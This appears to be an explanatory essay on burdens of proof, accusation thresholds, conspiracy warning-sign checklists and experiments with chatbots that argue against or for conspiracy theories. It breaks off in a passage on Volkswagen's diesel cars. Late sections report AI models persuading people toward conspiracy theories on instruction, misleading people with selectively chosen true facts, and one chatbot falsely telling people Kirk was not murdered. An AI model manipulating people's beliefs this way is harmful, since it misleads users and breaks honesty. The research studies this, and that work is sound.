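Dare and Kingsbury think that on questions of safety, as in law, one side should carry the burden of proof. If a handyman asks whether a borrowed ladder is safe, the owner should have to show that it is, because a fall is much worse than an uncleaned gutter. But where people only want to know the truth, both sides should have to give reasons. In the 1980s the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported that a bacterium was linked to stomach ulcers, but most specialists went on treating excess acid as the cause. A professional society turned down Marshall's report for its 1983 meeting,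 although it accepted 59 of the 67 reports submitted. The US National Institutes of Health didn't recommend antibiotics for ulcers until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the specialists demanded too much of the new theory because they treated the old one as the default.

They add that an established account may only seem to have a lighter burden of proof. Someone who says fire brought down the World Trade Center has to give reasons just as much as someone who blames explosives, but can point to investigations that engineers have already carried out.

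Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, defend uneven burdens of proof by separating the duty to have evidence for a view from the duty to supply it in a discussion. They agree with Dare and Kingsbury that people who seek only the truth should all have evidence for what they believe. But nobody has time to argue for everything, so it is often efficient to expect one side to argue first. If someone announces that the Crimean War never happened, asking them why is a better use of time than trying to refute them, especially since they can call every document a fake.

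These positions are compatible, and together they sensibly require the person who alleges an improbable plot to speak first. But this settles only the order of the conversation. Aijaz and colleagues also suggest that a claimant can sometimes even out the burden of proof without proving anything, for instance by explaining that the information came from a government leak. After that, replying "you have the burden of proof" is not enough.

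### Shifting the burden onto critics

The simplest way to shift the burden of proof is to say "prove it didn't happen". Critics usually can't, because the claim covers too many times and places. Nobody can show, for example, that no alien spacecraft has ever landed anywhere. But we would expect them to fail whether or not one had landed, so their failure is no evidence that one did. A fair reply is to ask where and when the event took place and what traces it should have left, so that people can check the claim.

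Sometimes a critic could prove the negative but shouldn't have to. Pigliucci and Boudry say they could easily show that they weren't carrying a million dollars, but they needn't empty their pockets whenever someone insinuates that they are. Leonard Pozner's six-year-old son Noah died in the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and people who thought the shooting was a hoax demanded proof that the boy had existed. Pozner published his son's death certificate, and a book co-edited by James Fetzer, a retired philosophy professor, called it a fake. Pozner sued in Wisconsin and took a DNA test to show that he was Noah's father. In 2019 the judge ruled that Fetzer had defamed Pozner, and a jury awarded Pozner $450,000.

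Someone who is "just asking questions" doesn't openly claim anything. Räikkä and Baďurová (2025), in *On the Ethics of the New Conspiracism*, explain that people who assert something become answerable for its truth. A speaker who wonders aloud whether Barack Obama was born in Kenya does much of the damage of an accusation but has to defend only the weaker claim that he might have been. Räikkä and Baďurová separately discuss people who spread absurd claims they don't mean, such as that Joe Biden is a lizard, to show which political side they are on. They compare these people to a colleague who responds to a proposal by rolling their eyes, laughing and saying something obviously silly, and so criticises it without saying anything others could criticise. They conclude that people who blame others in public debate should make assertions.

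People can still raise questions before they are sure, since many investigations begin with a question. A genuine question usually goes to somebody who might know the answer, and the person asking can say what answer would satisfy them. "Who signed the contract, and may we see it?" meets both conditions. A fair response to a loaded question is therefore "Are you saying that this happened, and what would persuade you that it didn't?" If the person isn't claiming that it happened, there is no claim to rebut.

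A third tactic is to present so many small anomalies that nobody can answer them all. If each of 200 points takes an hour to check, a critic needs five working weeks to answer a list compiled in an afternoon. Pigliucci and Boudry consider it futile to try. Even committed sceptics admit that they can't explain a small percentage of UFO sightings, perhaps up to 10%. Pigliucci and Boudry argue that this doesn't show that aliens caused them, because investigators have limited time, the evidence is sometimes gone, and even successful sciences always have unsolved puzzles. A sceptic only needs to offer a plausible ordinary explanation, because the believer has to rule it out.

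That is a fair answer to a long list of weak points, but a random sample may miss a strong one. If 20 of the 200 points are sound, a random ten will miss all of them about a third of the time. It is better to ask the person who made the list to choose the three strongest points and agree that the argument depends on them. If those three fail, the critic can reasonably stop.

The last tactic is to replace each refuted point with a new one. Opponents of evolution challenged biologists to describe how a complex organ could have evolved. Pigliucci and Boudry report that when biologists described possible routes, the challengers demanded the actual history. This new demand obscured the fact that the biologists had already answered the original objection, which was that no route was possible.

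In a fair answer, the two sides agree on what would settle a point before anyone looks into it, and they keep a record of the results. When a point fails, the claim's odds should return to what they were without it. The failures are also evidence of how reliable the source is. A rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success after *s* successes in *n* tries as (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), provided one knew nothing about the source at the start. If someone's first ten points have all failed, the eleventh has about a 1 in 12 chance of holding up, so a document that anyone can check still deserves a look.

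### When an argument from ignorance is sound

An argument from ignorance infers that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Pigliucci and Boudry give reasonable examples of such arguments, though textbooks often list the form as a fallacy. A biologist who discovers a new species assumes that it uses DNA because nothing suggests otherwise. Senator Joseph McCarthy used the same form of argument in 1950 when he counted someone as a suspected Communist because there was "nothing in the files to disprove" it.

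The two cases differ in what one would expect to find. Every known animal and plant uses DNA, so the biologist starts with a very high prior. McCarthy's argument depends on how often a government file would contain proof that an innocent person wasn't a Communist. If 1% of innocent people's files contained such proof, its absence would have a likelihood ratio of 100 to 99, or about 1.01, which is almost no evidence of Communism. Pigliucci and Boudry also object on prudential grounds, because a false accusation does more harm than overlooking a sympathiser. They suggest that McCarthy may have weighed those harms differently. But that could at most justify investigating more people, and it couldn't make an empty file evidence that someone was a Communist.

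The argument is sound if someone competent has looked in the right place and would probably have found something if the claim were true. The earlier calculation about searching a plant's emails is an example. Gaps in the fossil record aren't good evidence against evolution, because very few animals leave fossils. Pigliucci and Boudry are more confident that UFOs would have left evidence by now. People have been reporting them since 1947, but no one has produced a clear film or a piece of a spacecraft.

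Institutions misuse the argument too. "There is no evidence that the bridge is unsafe" is reassuring only if engineers have inspected it recently. Similarly, how much an official's statement that there is no evidence of wrongdoing means depends on who looked, what they could see and when they looked.

### When the accused holds the records

An institution can also shift the burden unfairly by telling its critics to prove their case while refusing to let them see the evidence. The British Post Office did this to the people who ran its branches. From 1999 its new accounting system, Horizon, reported shortfalls that many of them couldn't explain. The Post Office insisted the system was reliable and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. The branch managers couldn't see the records that would have shown how Horizon went wrong, and the Post Office repeatedly failed to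 disclose what it knew about the system's faults.

In 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It said that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown in Horizon as a real loss and expecting the accused to show otherwise.

Dare and Kingsbury mention that the law in most countries makes taxpayers show how much they earned, because they keep the records. Aijaz and colleagues argue more generally that it is usually more efficient for the side with the evidence to share it than for everyone else to search for it. By this reasoning, the Post Office should have had to produce Horizon's error logs as soon as several managers reported the same unexplained losses.

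But Dare and Kingsbury also describe the opposite rule. A used-car buyer has to check the car, even though the seller knows far more about it, because the seller has a motive to hide its faults. The tax rule works because the authorities can penalise people who don't cooperate. Where nobody can force an institution to open its files, its critics are more like the car buyer and have to look for evidence the institution doesn't control. The institution's burden is only to produce the records, not to disprove whatever anyone imagines it did. A critic who wants the records should first give some reason for suspicion, and Pozner's accusers never had one.

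### Destroyed and withheld evidence

If someone destroys or withholds evidence that they should have produced, a court may infer that it would have counted against them. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't return them. Nobody could say what the stones had been worth, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the best quality that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them.

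The strength of the inference depends on how often innocent people would have done the same. Here is how it might work, using illustrative percentages, for a hospital that has a 10% chance of having covered up deaths.

| What the hospital did | Chance if it covered up deaths | Chance if it didn't | Probability of a cover-up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted old records on schedule, before anyone complained | 30% | 30% | 10% |
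| Refused a journalist's request to see the records | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Wiped the records after a court ordered it to keep them | 20% | 0.5% | 82% |

Many honest hospitals would refuse the journalist to protect patients' privacy, so a refusal means little. Very few would defy a court order.

The legal rule has similar limits. Since 2015, US federal courts may tell a civil jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to keep the other side from using them, not if it was just careless. American prosecutors also can't ask a jury to infer guilt from a defendant's refusal to testify. Arthur Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of documents about Enron in 2001, and a jury convicted the firm the next year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the staff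 knew they were doing wrong.

Outside court, people tend to infer too much from missing records. The wiped files in the table make it more likely that the hospital hid deaths, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether the health ministry knew.

### How much proof an action needs

The required probability depends on what one plans to do with the claim, whether that is to set it aside, investigate it, believe it or accuse somebody in public. Let F be the cost of acting on a false claim (a false alarm) and M the cost of failing to act on a true one (a miss). If the claim has probability *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × M. Acting is better when the second is larger, which happens when

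*p* > F ÷ (F + M)

If an inquiry would waste 1 unit of effort when a claim is false, and skipping it would allow 50 units of harm when the claim is true, the inquiry is justified when the claim's probability is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a false public accusation does 20 units of harm and staying silent about a true one does 1, the accusation is justified only when its probability of being true is above 20/21, or about 95%.

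| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Take a product off sale while testing it | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Award money in a civil case | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Convict someone of a crime | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Publicly accuse a named person | 20 | 1 | 95% |

The costs are rough judgements, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. The threshold for opening an inquiry also assumes that the inquiry would find the truth. If it had only a 50% chance of uncovering a real plot, it would prevent half as much harm on average, and the threshold would rise to about 4%.

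The 91% comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many people read this as a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) explains that such a threshold won't necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. If 800 defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and 200 are each 20% likely, juries with a 91% threshold would convict the 800, of whom 40 are innocent, and acquit the 200, of whom 40 are guilty. That is one wrongful acquittal for each wrongful conviction.

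The harm of silence can also be much higher than 1. If a nurse thinks a surgeon is killing patients and every authority has ignored the complaints, staying silent might do as much harm as a false accusation, and the threshold would fall to 50%. This is why whistleblowers should normally try confidential channels first and may be right to go public when those fail.

A believer could use the formula to justify almost any accusation by claiming enormous stakes. If a secret group were planning to kill millions, silence could do so much harm that even a tiny probability of the plot would seem to justify naming its members. But the formula compares only accusing with staying silent. Someone who can investigate first should compare accusing with investigating, which gets most of the benefit without the risk of ruining innocent people. Claiming a huge harm also doesn't make it probable, and most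 theories about plots of that size start with a very low prior probability.

### What a false accusation costs

The radio host Alex Jones told his audience for years that the Sandy Hook shooting, which killed twenty children and six adults, was a hoax. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Connecticut appellate court reverses $150 million in punitive damages against Alex Jones* (2024), he falsely claimed that the victims' relatives were paid actors in a plot to bring in gun control. Connecticut Public (2023) reported that strangers went to some families' homes and confronted others in public, and that some relatives received death and rape threats. In 2017 a Florida woman went to prison for threatening to kill Pozner.

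Relatives of the victims and an FBI agent who had responded to the shooting sued Jones in Connecticut, and they never had to prove at trial that he had defamed them. According to the Connecticut Appellate Court's *Lafferty v. Jones* (2024), the trial judge entered a default against Jones and his company because they had repeatedly and wilfully failed to hand over evidence and had violated a protective order. A default means the court treats the defendant as liable and holds a hearing only on damages. It is a harsher response to withheld evidence than an adverse inference. Education Week (2021) quoted the judge as describing "a pattern of obstructive conduct".

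The court entered this judgment by default, to punish obstruction and without weighing the evidence, so it doesn't prove that the shooting happened. The proof is in the death certificates, the police investigation and the testimony of the people who were there. Jones said under oath in August 2022 that he now believed the shooting was "100% real".

In October 2022 the jury awarded the families and the agent $965 million, and the judge added $473 million. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that the appeal court unanimously upheld the jury's award, citing the threats and harassment the families had suffered. Horvitz & Levy note that the court removed $150 million in punitive damages but left about $322 million for lawyers' fees. A Texas jury had separately awarded nearly $50 million to the parents of another murdered child. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's appeal in the Connecticut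 case in October 2025. Because Jones and his company filed for bankruptcy, the families will probably receive only a small part of the money.

### The ethics of accusing

In *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*, the philosopher Patrick Stokes accepts that some conspiracy theories are true but argues that accusing people of conspiracy has a moral downside, so people should be reluctant even to entertain such theories. He expects this reluctance to exclude many of them from serious investigation.

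Dentith (2016), in *In Defence of Particularism*, agrees that accusing someone is morally serious and should have to meet a threshold, but replies that people can theorise about a conspiracy without accusing anyone. James Tracy, a professor of communications, suspected that mass shootings in the United States were staged. Dentith thinks it was acceptable to theorise about this, and that Tracy's fatal error was to insist that a bereaved father produce his son's birth certificate.

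The distinction is sound but doesn't work for every theory. Someone can suspect that an unknown official leaked a document without accusing any particular person. But the theory that nobody died at Sandy Hook implies that every grieving parent is lying, so anyone who publishes it accuses them, even without naming them. Dentith admits in a footnote that every claim of conspiracy contains some low-level accusation. The more easily readers can identify the people a theory accuses, the closer publishing it comes to publicly accusing them, and the more evidence the theory needs.

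Other philosophers object that Stokes ignores the harm silence can do. In *Conspiracy Theories, Deplorables, and Defectibility*, Pigden argues that routinely dismissing conspiracy theories does more harm than judging each one on its evidence. In *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, Basham complains that a general presumption against conspiracy theories, whether moral or epistemic, settles what people should think before they have thought about it.

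The threshold formula supports part of each view. As Stokes says, the harm a false accusation does is a reason to demand more evidence before accusing anyone. But that harm doesn't make the theory less likely to be true, and it is a much weaker reason against a discreet inquiry, which can begin at a probability of 2%. Stokes's reticence is most convincing when the investigation is itself public, as when amateurs online pick out suspects and contact them.

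In a later exchange of emails, *Corresponding Conspiracy Theory Theorists, Part III* (Dentith and Stokes, 2024), Stokes argues that trusting others is partly a moral matter and not just a prediction about how they will behave. A person whose partner has been unfaithful feels betrayed, and telling them that about a fifth of people cheat would miss the point. Dentith accepts that people may need to trust one another by default but doesn't extend this to institutions, which Dentith thinks have shown they don't deserve it. Accusing a friend or neighbour should therefore require firmer evidence than accusing someone in an institution.

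One good argument for this difference doesn't depend on how trustworthy institutions are. A government department can answer an accusation with lawyers, press officers and its own records, and its staff don't usually have strangers turning up at their homes. A false accusation against it therefore does less harm than one against an individual, so the threshold is lower. If making a false accusation did 2 units of harm and failing to make a true one did 3, an accusation would need a probability of only 40%. But an accuser who goes on to name one of the department's clerks has to meet the higher threshold.

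## Warning-sign checklists and how well people tell good claims from bad

Even if a 2% chance of being true would justify investigating an accusation, people hear far more accusations than they could investigate. So they decide which ones to ignore using signs such as how wild a claim sounds or how its supporters argue. Like any other evidence, a sign is useful only if its likelihood ratio is far from 1.

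### Weak and strong suspicion

Weak suspicion, which Dentith allows towards mature theories, is a reason to put off investigating them. Someone with a strong suspicion has looked into a theory and thinks it unsupported or even false. Dentith argues that a theory's general features normally justify only weak suspicion. This applies to theories that are mature, recurrent or fantastical, and to those alleging a plot that nobody has defected from.

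A recurrent theory repeats a story that has already failed. After nearly every mass shooting in the United States, someone says that the government staged it to bring in gun control, and for centuries people have blamed Jews for disasters. Dentith points out that a familiar story could still be true this time. Climate scientists have often faced false accusations of faking their results. But if some of them gave up on governments and secretly agreed to exaggerate, an accusation that sounded just like the old ones would be true. So new evidence for a recurrent theory deserves a fresh look.

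A theory's recurrence affects its probability as well as its priority for investigation. If 100 earlier claims of a staged shooting have all failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1 in 102 chance of being true.

Räikkä and Basham call theories "fantastical" when they go far beyond what most people can accept, such as David Icke's claim that interdimensional lizard people rule the world. Dentith replies that what counts as fantastical depends on what the listener already believes. Icke seems to know this, since he lectures for several hours before he mentions the reptiles. Some true stories also sound fantastical. In the 1950s and 1960s, the CIA paid prostitutes to bring men to an apartment in San Francisco, where the men unknowingly took LSD and an agent then watched them through a two-way mirror. But that scheme required only drugs, money and callous officials, all of which people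 knew to exist. The existence of lizard people would overturn most of biology, so Icke's claim deserves a far lower prior probability.

Dentith adds that two or more of these features can justify strong suspicion, because a well-supported theory would hardly ever have several. This reasoning holds only if the features are fairly independent. Suppose each one is three times as common among false theories as among true ones. Two independent features would then cut the odds that a theory is true by a factor of nine. But Dentith describes recurrent theories as mature ones in new packaging, so nearly every recurrent theory will also count as mature, and noticing both adds little to noticing one.

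### The CONSPIR list

The best-known checklist comes from *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* (2020), by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and the climate communication researcher John Cook. It describes seven traits of conspiratorial thinking whose initials spell CONSPIR.

The C stands for contradictory beliefs. Believers accept ideas that can't both be true, because rejecting the official account matters more to them than consistency. The usual example is believing both that somebody murdered Princess Diana and that she faked her own death. The evidence that people believe both is weak. In 2012 psychologists reported that the more people agreed with one theory, the more they agreed with the other. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues showed in 2023 that this pattern came mainly from people who rejected both.

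O is overriding suspicion, a distrust of official accounts so extreme that believers reject anything that doesn't fit their theory. N is nefarious intent, meaning that the supposed plotters never have harmless motives. S is "something must be wrong", which describes people who give up a particular claim but still believe the official account is a deception. P is the persecuted victim, which describes how believers see themselves as both the targets of the plot and the heroes who resist it. I is immunity to evidence, which Napolitano calls self-insulation. R is re-interpreting randomness, which means treating accidents as part of the plan. After the attack on the Pentagon on 11 September, for example, some people saw its unbroken windows as a clue.

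Scholars behind the handbook say in a World Economic Forum article (2020) that the film *Plandemic*, which spread widely in May 2020, shows all seven warning signs. In the film, the former researcher Judy Mikovits says that the new coronavirus came out of a laboratory, but also that masks make people ill by activating viruses they already carry.

The seven traits aren't equally useful. Nefarious intent is a weak guide to whether a claim is true, because anyone who accuses a company of fraud, rightly or wrongly, attributes a bad motive to it. Feeling persecuted is an unreliable warning sign in a whistleblower such as Thomas Drake, whom the government did prosecute. Immunity to evidence is a better warning sign, because people who can dismiss any counter-evidence would keep believing their theory even if it were false.

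### Running the list on Watergate

Lewandowsky and Cook accept that real conspiracies exist but say people rarely discover them by thinking like conspiracy theorists. Watergate is a good test because two very different sources described the same plot while Nixon was still denying it.

Martha Mitchell's husband, John, ran Nixon's re-election campaign. Days after the Watergate break-in, she phoned the reporter Helen Thomas to complain about the campaign's dirty tricks, and the line went dead. She later said that a security guard had pulled the phone from the wall and kept her in a California hotel room, and that a doctor had sedated her by force. Nixon's aides told reporters that she drank. In 1975 James McCord, one of the burglars, said that her story was basically true. Psychologists now use the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for cases where a clinician mistakes a patient's true account for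 a delusion.

The other source was the *Washington Post*, where Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein covered the story.

| Trait | Martha Mitchell | Woodward and Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | No | No |
| Overriding suspicion | Partly: she distrusted the White House but confided in reporters | No |
| Nefarious intent | Yes | Yes |
| Something must be wrong | Yes: she expected deceit from the campaign in general | No: they questioned particular statements |
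| Persecuted victim | Yes: she called herself a "political prisoner" | No |
| Immune to evidence | Partly: official denials didn't move her | No: they admitted a mistake about a witness's testimony |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Yes: she tied a burglary in Washington to her own treatment in California | No: they traced a $25,000 campaign cheque to a burglar's bank account |

Mitchell clearly shows four of the seven traits and partly shows two more, while the reporters show one. Yet Mitchell and the reporters were both right, so the list measures how people argue, not whether the plot was real. Anyone scoring the case today knows how it ended and may be too lenient. A reader in 1972 who thought Mitchell was unstable could easily have said she showed six of the traits.

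The case supports Lewandowsky and Cook's point about discovery, because reporters, prosecutors and senators exposed Nixon using cheques, testimony and tapes. But a reader who had used the list to decide whom to ignore would have ignored a witness who was telling the truth.

### A checklist as a test with error rates

A checklist works like a medical test, which can miss an illness or find one that isn't there. Suppose readers who use a list flag 80% of false theories and 30% of true ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 to 0.8, or 0.375, in favour of the theory. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.7 to 0.2, or 3.5. Here are the results for 1,000 claims at three different base rates:

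| Share of claims that are true | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Chance that a flagged claim is true | Chance that an unflagged claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 784 | 6 | 0.8% | 7% |
| 20% | 640 | 60 | 9% | 47% |
| 75% | 200 | 225 | 53% | 91% |

The 2% in the top row is realistic for the theories people talk about. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI system with web access check each one. It rated 91% of the theories false, 2% true, and the rest in between. The system would probably rate a plot that is still hidden as false, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

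When so few claims are true, a flag adds little, because the claim was already 98% likely to be false. The bigger danger is trusting a claim that passes, since 93% of those are false too. The bottom row uses the earlier example of accountants who accuse their own employers and are right 75% of the time. A reader who rejected every flagged accusation from these accountants would be wrong slightly more often than right. A checklist that is harmless on social media can therefore be dangerous for a fraud investigator to use.

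The 80% and 30% figures are assumptions. Measuring the actual values would require a fair mix of true and false claims, but the people who write these checklists usually start from notorious false theories.

### Finding the traits in text

*CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025), a computer science paper, is the largest attempt to apply CONSPIR systematically. It used 59 articles, 41 from an existing collection of conspiracy texts and 18 from the website GlobalResearch. Two trained annotators marked the passages that showed a trait, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. This produced 1,974 excerpts of about 100 words each. The dataset has six traits because the team merged "something must be wrong" with overriding suspicion, which readers could rarely tell apart in writing.

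The annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They almost never agreed on contradictory beliefs, which made up 1.6% of the labels. The most common labels were overriding suspicion and nefarious intent.

Bates and colleagues then tested whether language models could name an excerpt's main trait, or all its traits. They used an F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the right labels and adds few wrong ones. A score of 100 is perfect, and each trait counts equally. These are the best scores each method reached:

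| Method | Main trait | All traits |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing overriding suspicion | 17 | 14 |
| LaGoNN, a small classifier trained on the data | 52 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 43 |
| Human annotators | 70 | 62 |

The human scores are probably too high, because the researcher started from the annotators' answers when writing the answer key. Every excerpt had at least one trait, but the models often named none or defaulted to the two most common. Showing Llama 20 labelled examples usually made it perform worse, because most of the examples had those common traits.

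In another test, Bates and colleagues asked six models to rewrite texts to sound "more journalistic". The models complied without objection for 40% of the conspiracy excerpts and 20% of a set of false claims from fact-checkers. The excerpts were longer than the claims, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o, given the whole dataset, refused only about 10% of the requests, mostly when an excerpt showed nefarious intent or immunity to evidence. This is a problem for readers who judge claims by their tone, because software can now make a baseless claim sound like a news report in seconds.

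None of this shows whether false claims have these traits more often than true ones. Bates and colleagues say the traits describe how an argument is built, whether or not it is true, and they mention Watergate and NSA surveillance as theories that proved accurate. All the excerpts come from conspiracy articles, so we can't tell from them how often accurate reporting has the same traits. A better test would be to collect early accounts of alleged plots whose truth investigators have since settled, remove the names, and have readers who don't know the outcomes count the traits.

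### Teaching people to tell the difference

A lesson that makes people doubt every conspiracy theory will look successful in a study that asks only about false ones. Suppose people rate plausible theories at 60 out of 100 and implausible ones at 40. A lesson that lowers these ratings to 45 and 25 has made people more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart, since the gap is still 20 points.

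*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, reports that only half of the methods it covered changed people's beliefs at all. The most successful ones refuted a theory before people encountered it, which psychologists call inoculation.

O’Mahony, Murphy and Linehan (2024), in *True discernment or blind scepticism*, compared four methods in two studies with 1,766 people. The methods were priming, which tries to put people in a critical frame of mind; two forms of inoculation, one of which had people take an active part; and Discernment, which warned people against rejecting conspiracy theories blindly. Both forms of inoculation made people less likely to accept new implausible theories but no better at judging plausible ones. Only Discernment improved people's judgement of both kinds. The effects were small to moderate, and no method reliably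 changed how likely people thought hypothetical conspiracies were.

University College Cork's *Critical thinking training can reduce belief in conspiracy theories* says the researchers worried about methods that encourage people to dismiss every conspiracy claim. They measured judgement with a test that uses made-up theories, so nobody could rely on what they had already heard. *The Critical Thinking About Conspiracies (CTAC) Test* (2025) reports five studies of this test with 3,977 people, and finds that judging plausible theories and judging implausible ones are related but distinct skills. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition* describes research in which people with stronger thinking skills were less likely to endorse extremely implausible theories, but no less likely to endorse plausible ones.

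A test that uses made-up theories can't show whether a lesson makes people doubt real conspiracies. The test's designers also label a story "plausible" when they think it is well supported, so people learn to agree with the designers. Still, a lesson that lowers trust in well-supported fiction would probably also lower trust in well-supported news.

PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports on a review by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, who found that debunking had modest effects on average. Checking the dates, quotations and numbers in a particular theory tended to work better than ridicule or general rules about scepticism.

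### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

Few people know enough to check the details of every theory, so psychologists tried chatbots. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, report the trial mentioned earlier, two experiments with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants rated how sure they were of their theory from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the chatbot. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the people who discussed their theory with the chatbot ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

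To find out why these conversations work, the same researchers ran two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature of the conversation at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand 2026, *Just the Facts*). In the first, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The result did not clearly change when the researchers warned people that the chatbot would try to persuade them, presented the conversation as a debate or told the chatbot to keep its answers short. But when they told it to persuade without facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single written message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4. The first experiment could have missed differences of up to about six points between versions, so the changes that made no clear difference may still matter a little.

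These are large effects for a short conversation, but most people remained believers. In the second experiment, the average belief rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Who is speaking seems to matter less than what they say. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief fell whether people thought they were talking to a machine or to a person. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also works on one of the oldest recurring theories.

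The averages tell us almost nothing about how the chatbot affected belief in true conspiracies. If 2% of the theories in the 2024 experiments were true, about 44 of the 2,190 people held one, and the average would be much the same whether or not the chatbot talked them out of it.

### When nobody knows the facts yet

The risk of undermining a true belief is probably greatest just after an event, when there is little evidence either way. In July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally, and in September 2025 another killed the activist Charlie Kirk. Within two weeks of each shooting, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran an experiment with people who suspected a plot, 472 after the first shooting and 1,042 after the second. Some argued with a chatbot, some read a list of 15 facts and some discussed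 whether cats or dogs make better companions. The chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points more than the pet discussion and about 6 points more than the list.

Hardly anything was known about the man who shot Trump, so the chatbot used fewer facts than usual and more often advised people to be cautious and consult reliable sources. That was good advice, but it would have been equally good in the week after the Watergate break-in, when it would have lowered belief in a real conspiracy. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the chatbot wrongly said that nobody had murdered him. Costello and colleagues write that they expect, and hope, that this kind of debunking would fail against an actual conspiracy if there was evidence of one, but their experiments didn't test that.

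Two months after the first shooting, a gunman hid on one of Trump's properties. Among people who took a second survey, the odds of thinking that most people would never learn the truth about this new incident were about half as high for those who had argued with the chatbot as for the others. Their conversations had not covered the incident, so arguing with the chatbot seems to have made them less suspicious in general. That may be an improvement, but it could also be the blind scepticism that O'Mahony and colleagues warn about. After Kirk's murder, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church.

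### Chatbots that argue for them

The experiments that produced the 2% figure also tested the opposite use. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory they were unsure about. There was no control group, since earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who discussed something else. Belief changed by the following number of points:

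| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold to the public | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points even when its instructions were to raise it. In the first experiment, people thought the chatbot that argued for a theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the one that argued against it. But only 7% moved 40 points or more towards a theory, while 16% moved that far away from one. People were also less willing to repeat what they had heard in favour of a theory. In a mock social media task, conversations against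 a theory changed what people said they would post far more than conversations in favour of one.

Given these results, a chatbot could probably also talk people out of a true theory if instructed to. People can't check a dozen factual claims during a conversation, so they react to whatever sounds like evidence. Telling the chatbot to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting theories, partly because it sometimes began listing the facts and then argued against the theory instead.

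The chatbot could raise belief in the theories using only true facts, by choosing which ones to mention. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate statements, belief still rose by 5 to 11 points. Checking each statement is therefore not enough, just as a list of genuine oddities proves little without the record it came from.

A correction helped much more. After the first experiment, a second chatbot told people that the first had misled them and corrected its false claims. Their belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before they spoke to either chatbot. Nearly all the theories were false, so this was an improvement. If a theory had been true, the same drop would have left people further from the truth than when they started.

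## Two claims judged step by step: Volkswagen's diesel cars and the origin of Covid-19

A checklist or a chatbot can make people more or less suspicious, but judging a particular accusation means taking the earlier steps in order. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a good first case because the truth came out and dated documents record what people knew at each stage. The origin of Covid-19 is a harder case because it is still unresolved. Nobody has measured most of the probabilities needed to judge these cases, so the figures marked as assumed are guesses, and the important thing is how much the answer changes when they do.

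### The accusation against Volkswagen

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help to form smog. American regulators check a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a published pattern of speeds. The law forbids a "defeat device", a feature that weakens the pollution controls in normal driving without a good reason, such as protecting the engine. Volkswagen was accused of installing software that recognised the test, ran the controls properly during it and cut them back on the road.

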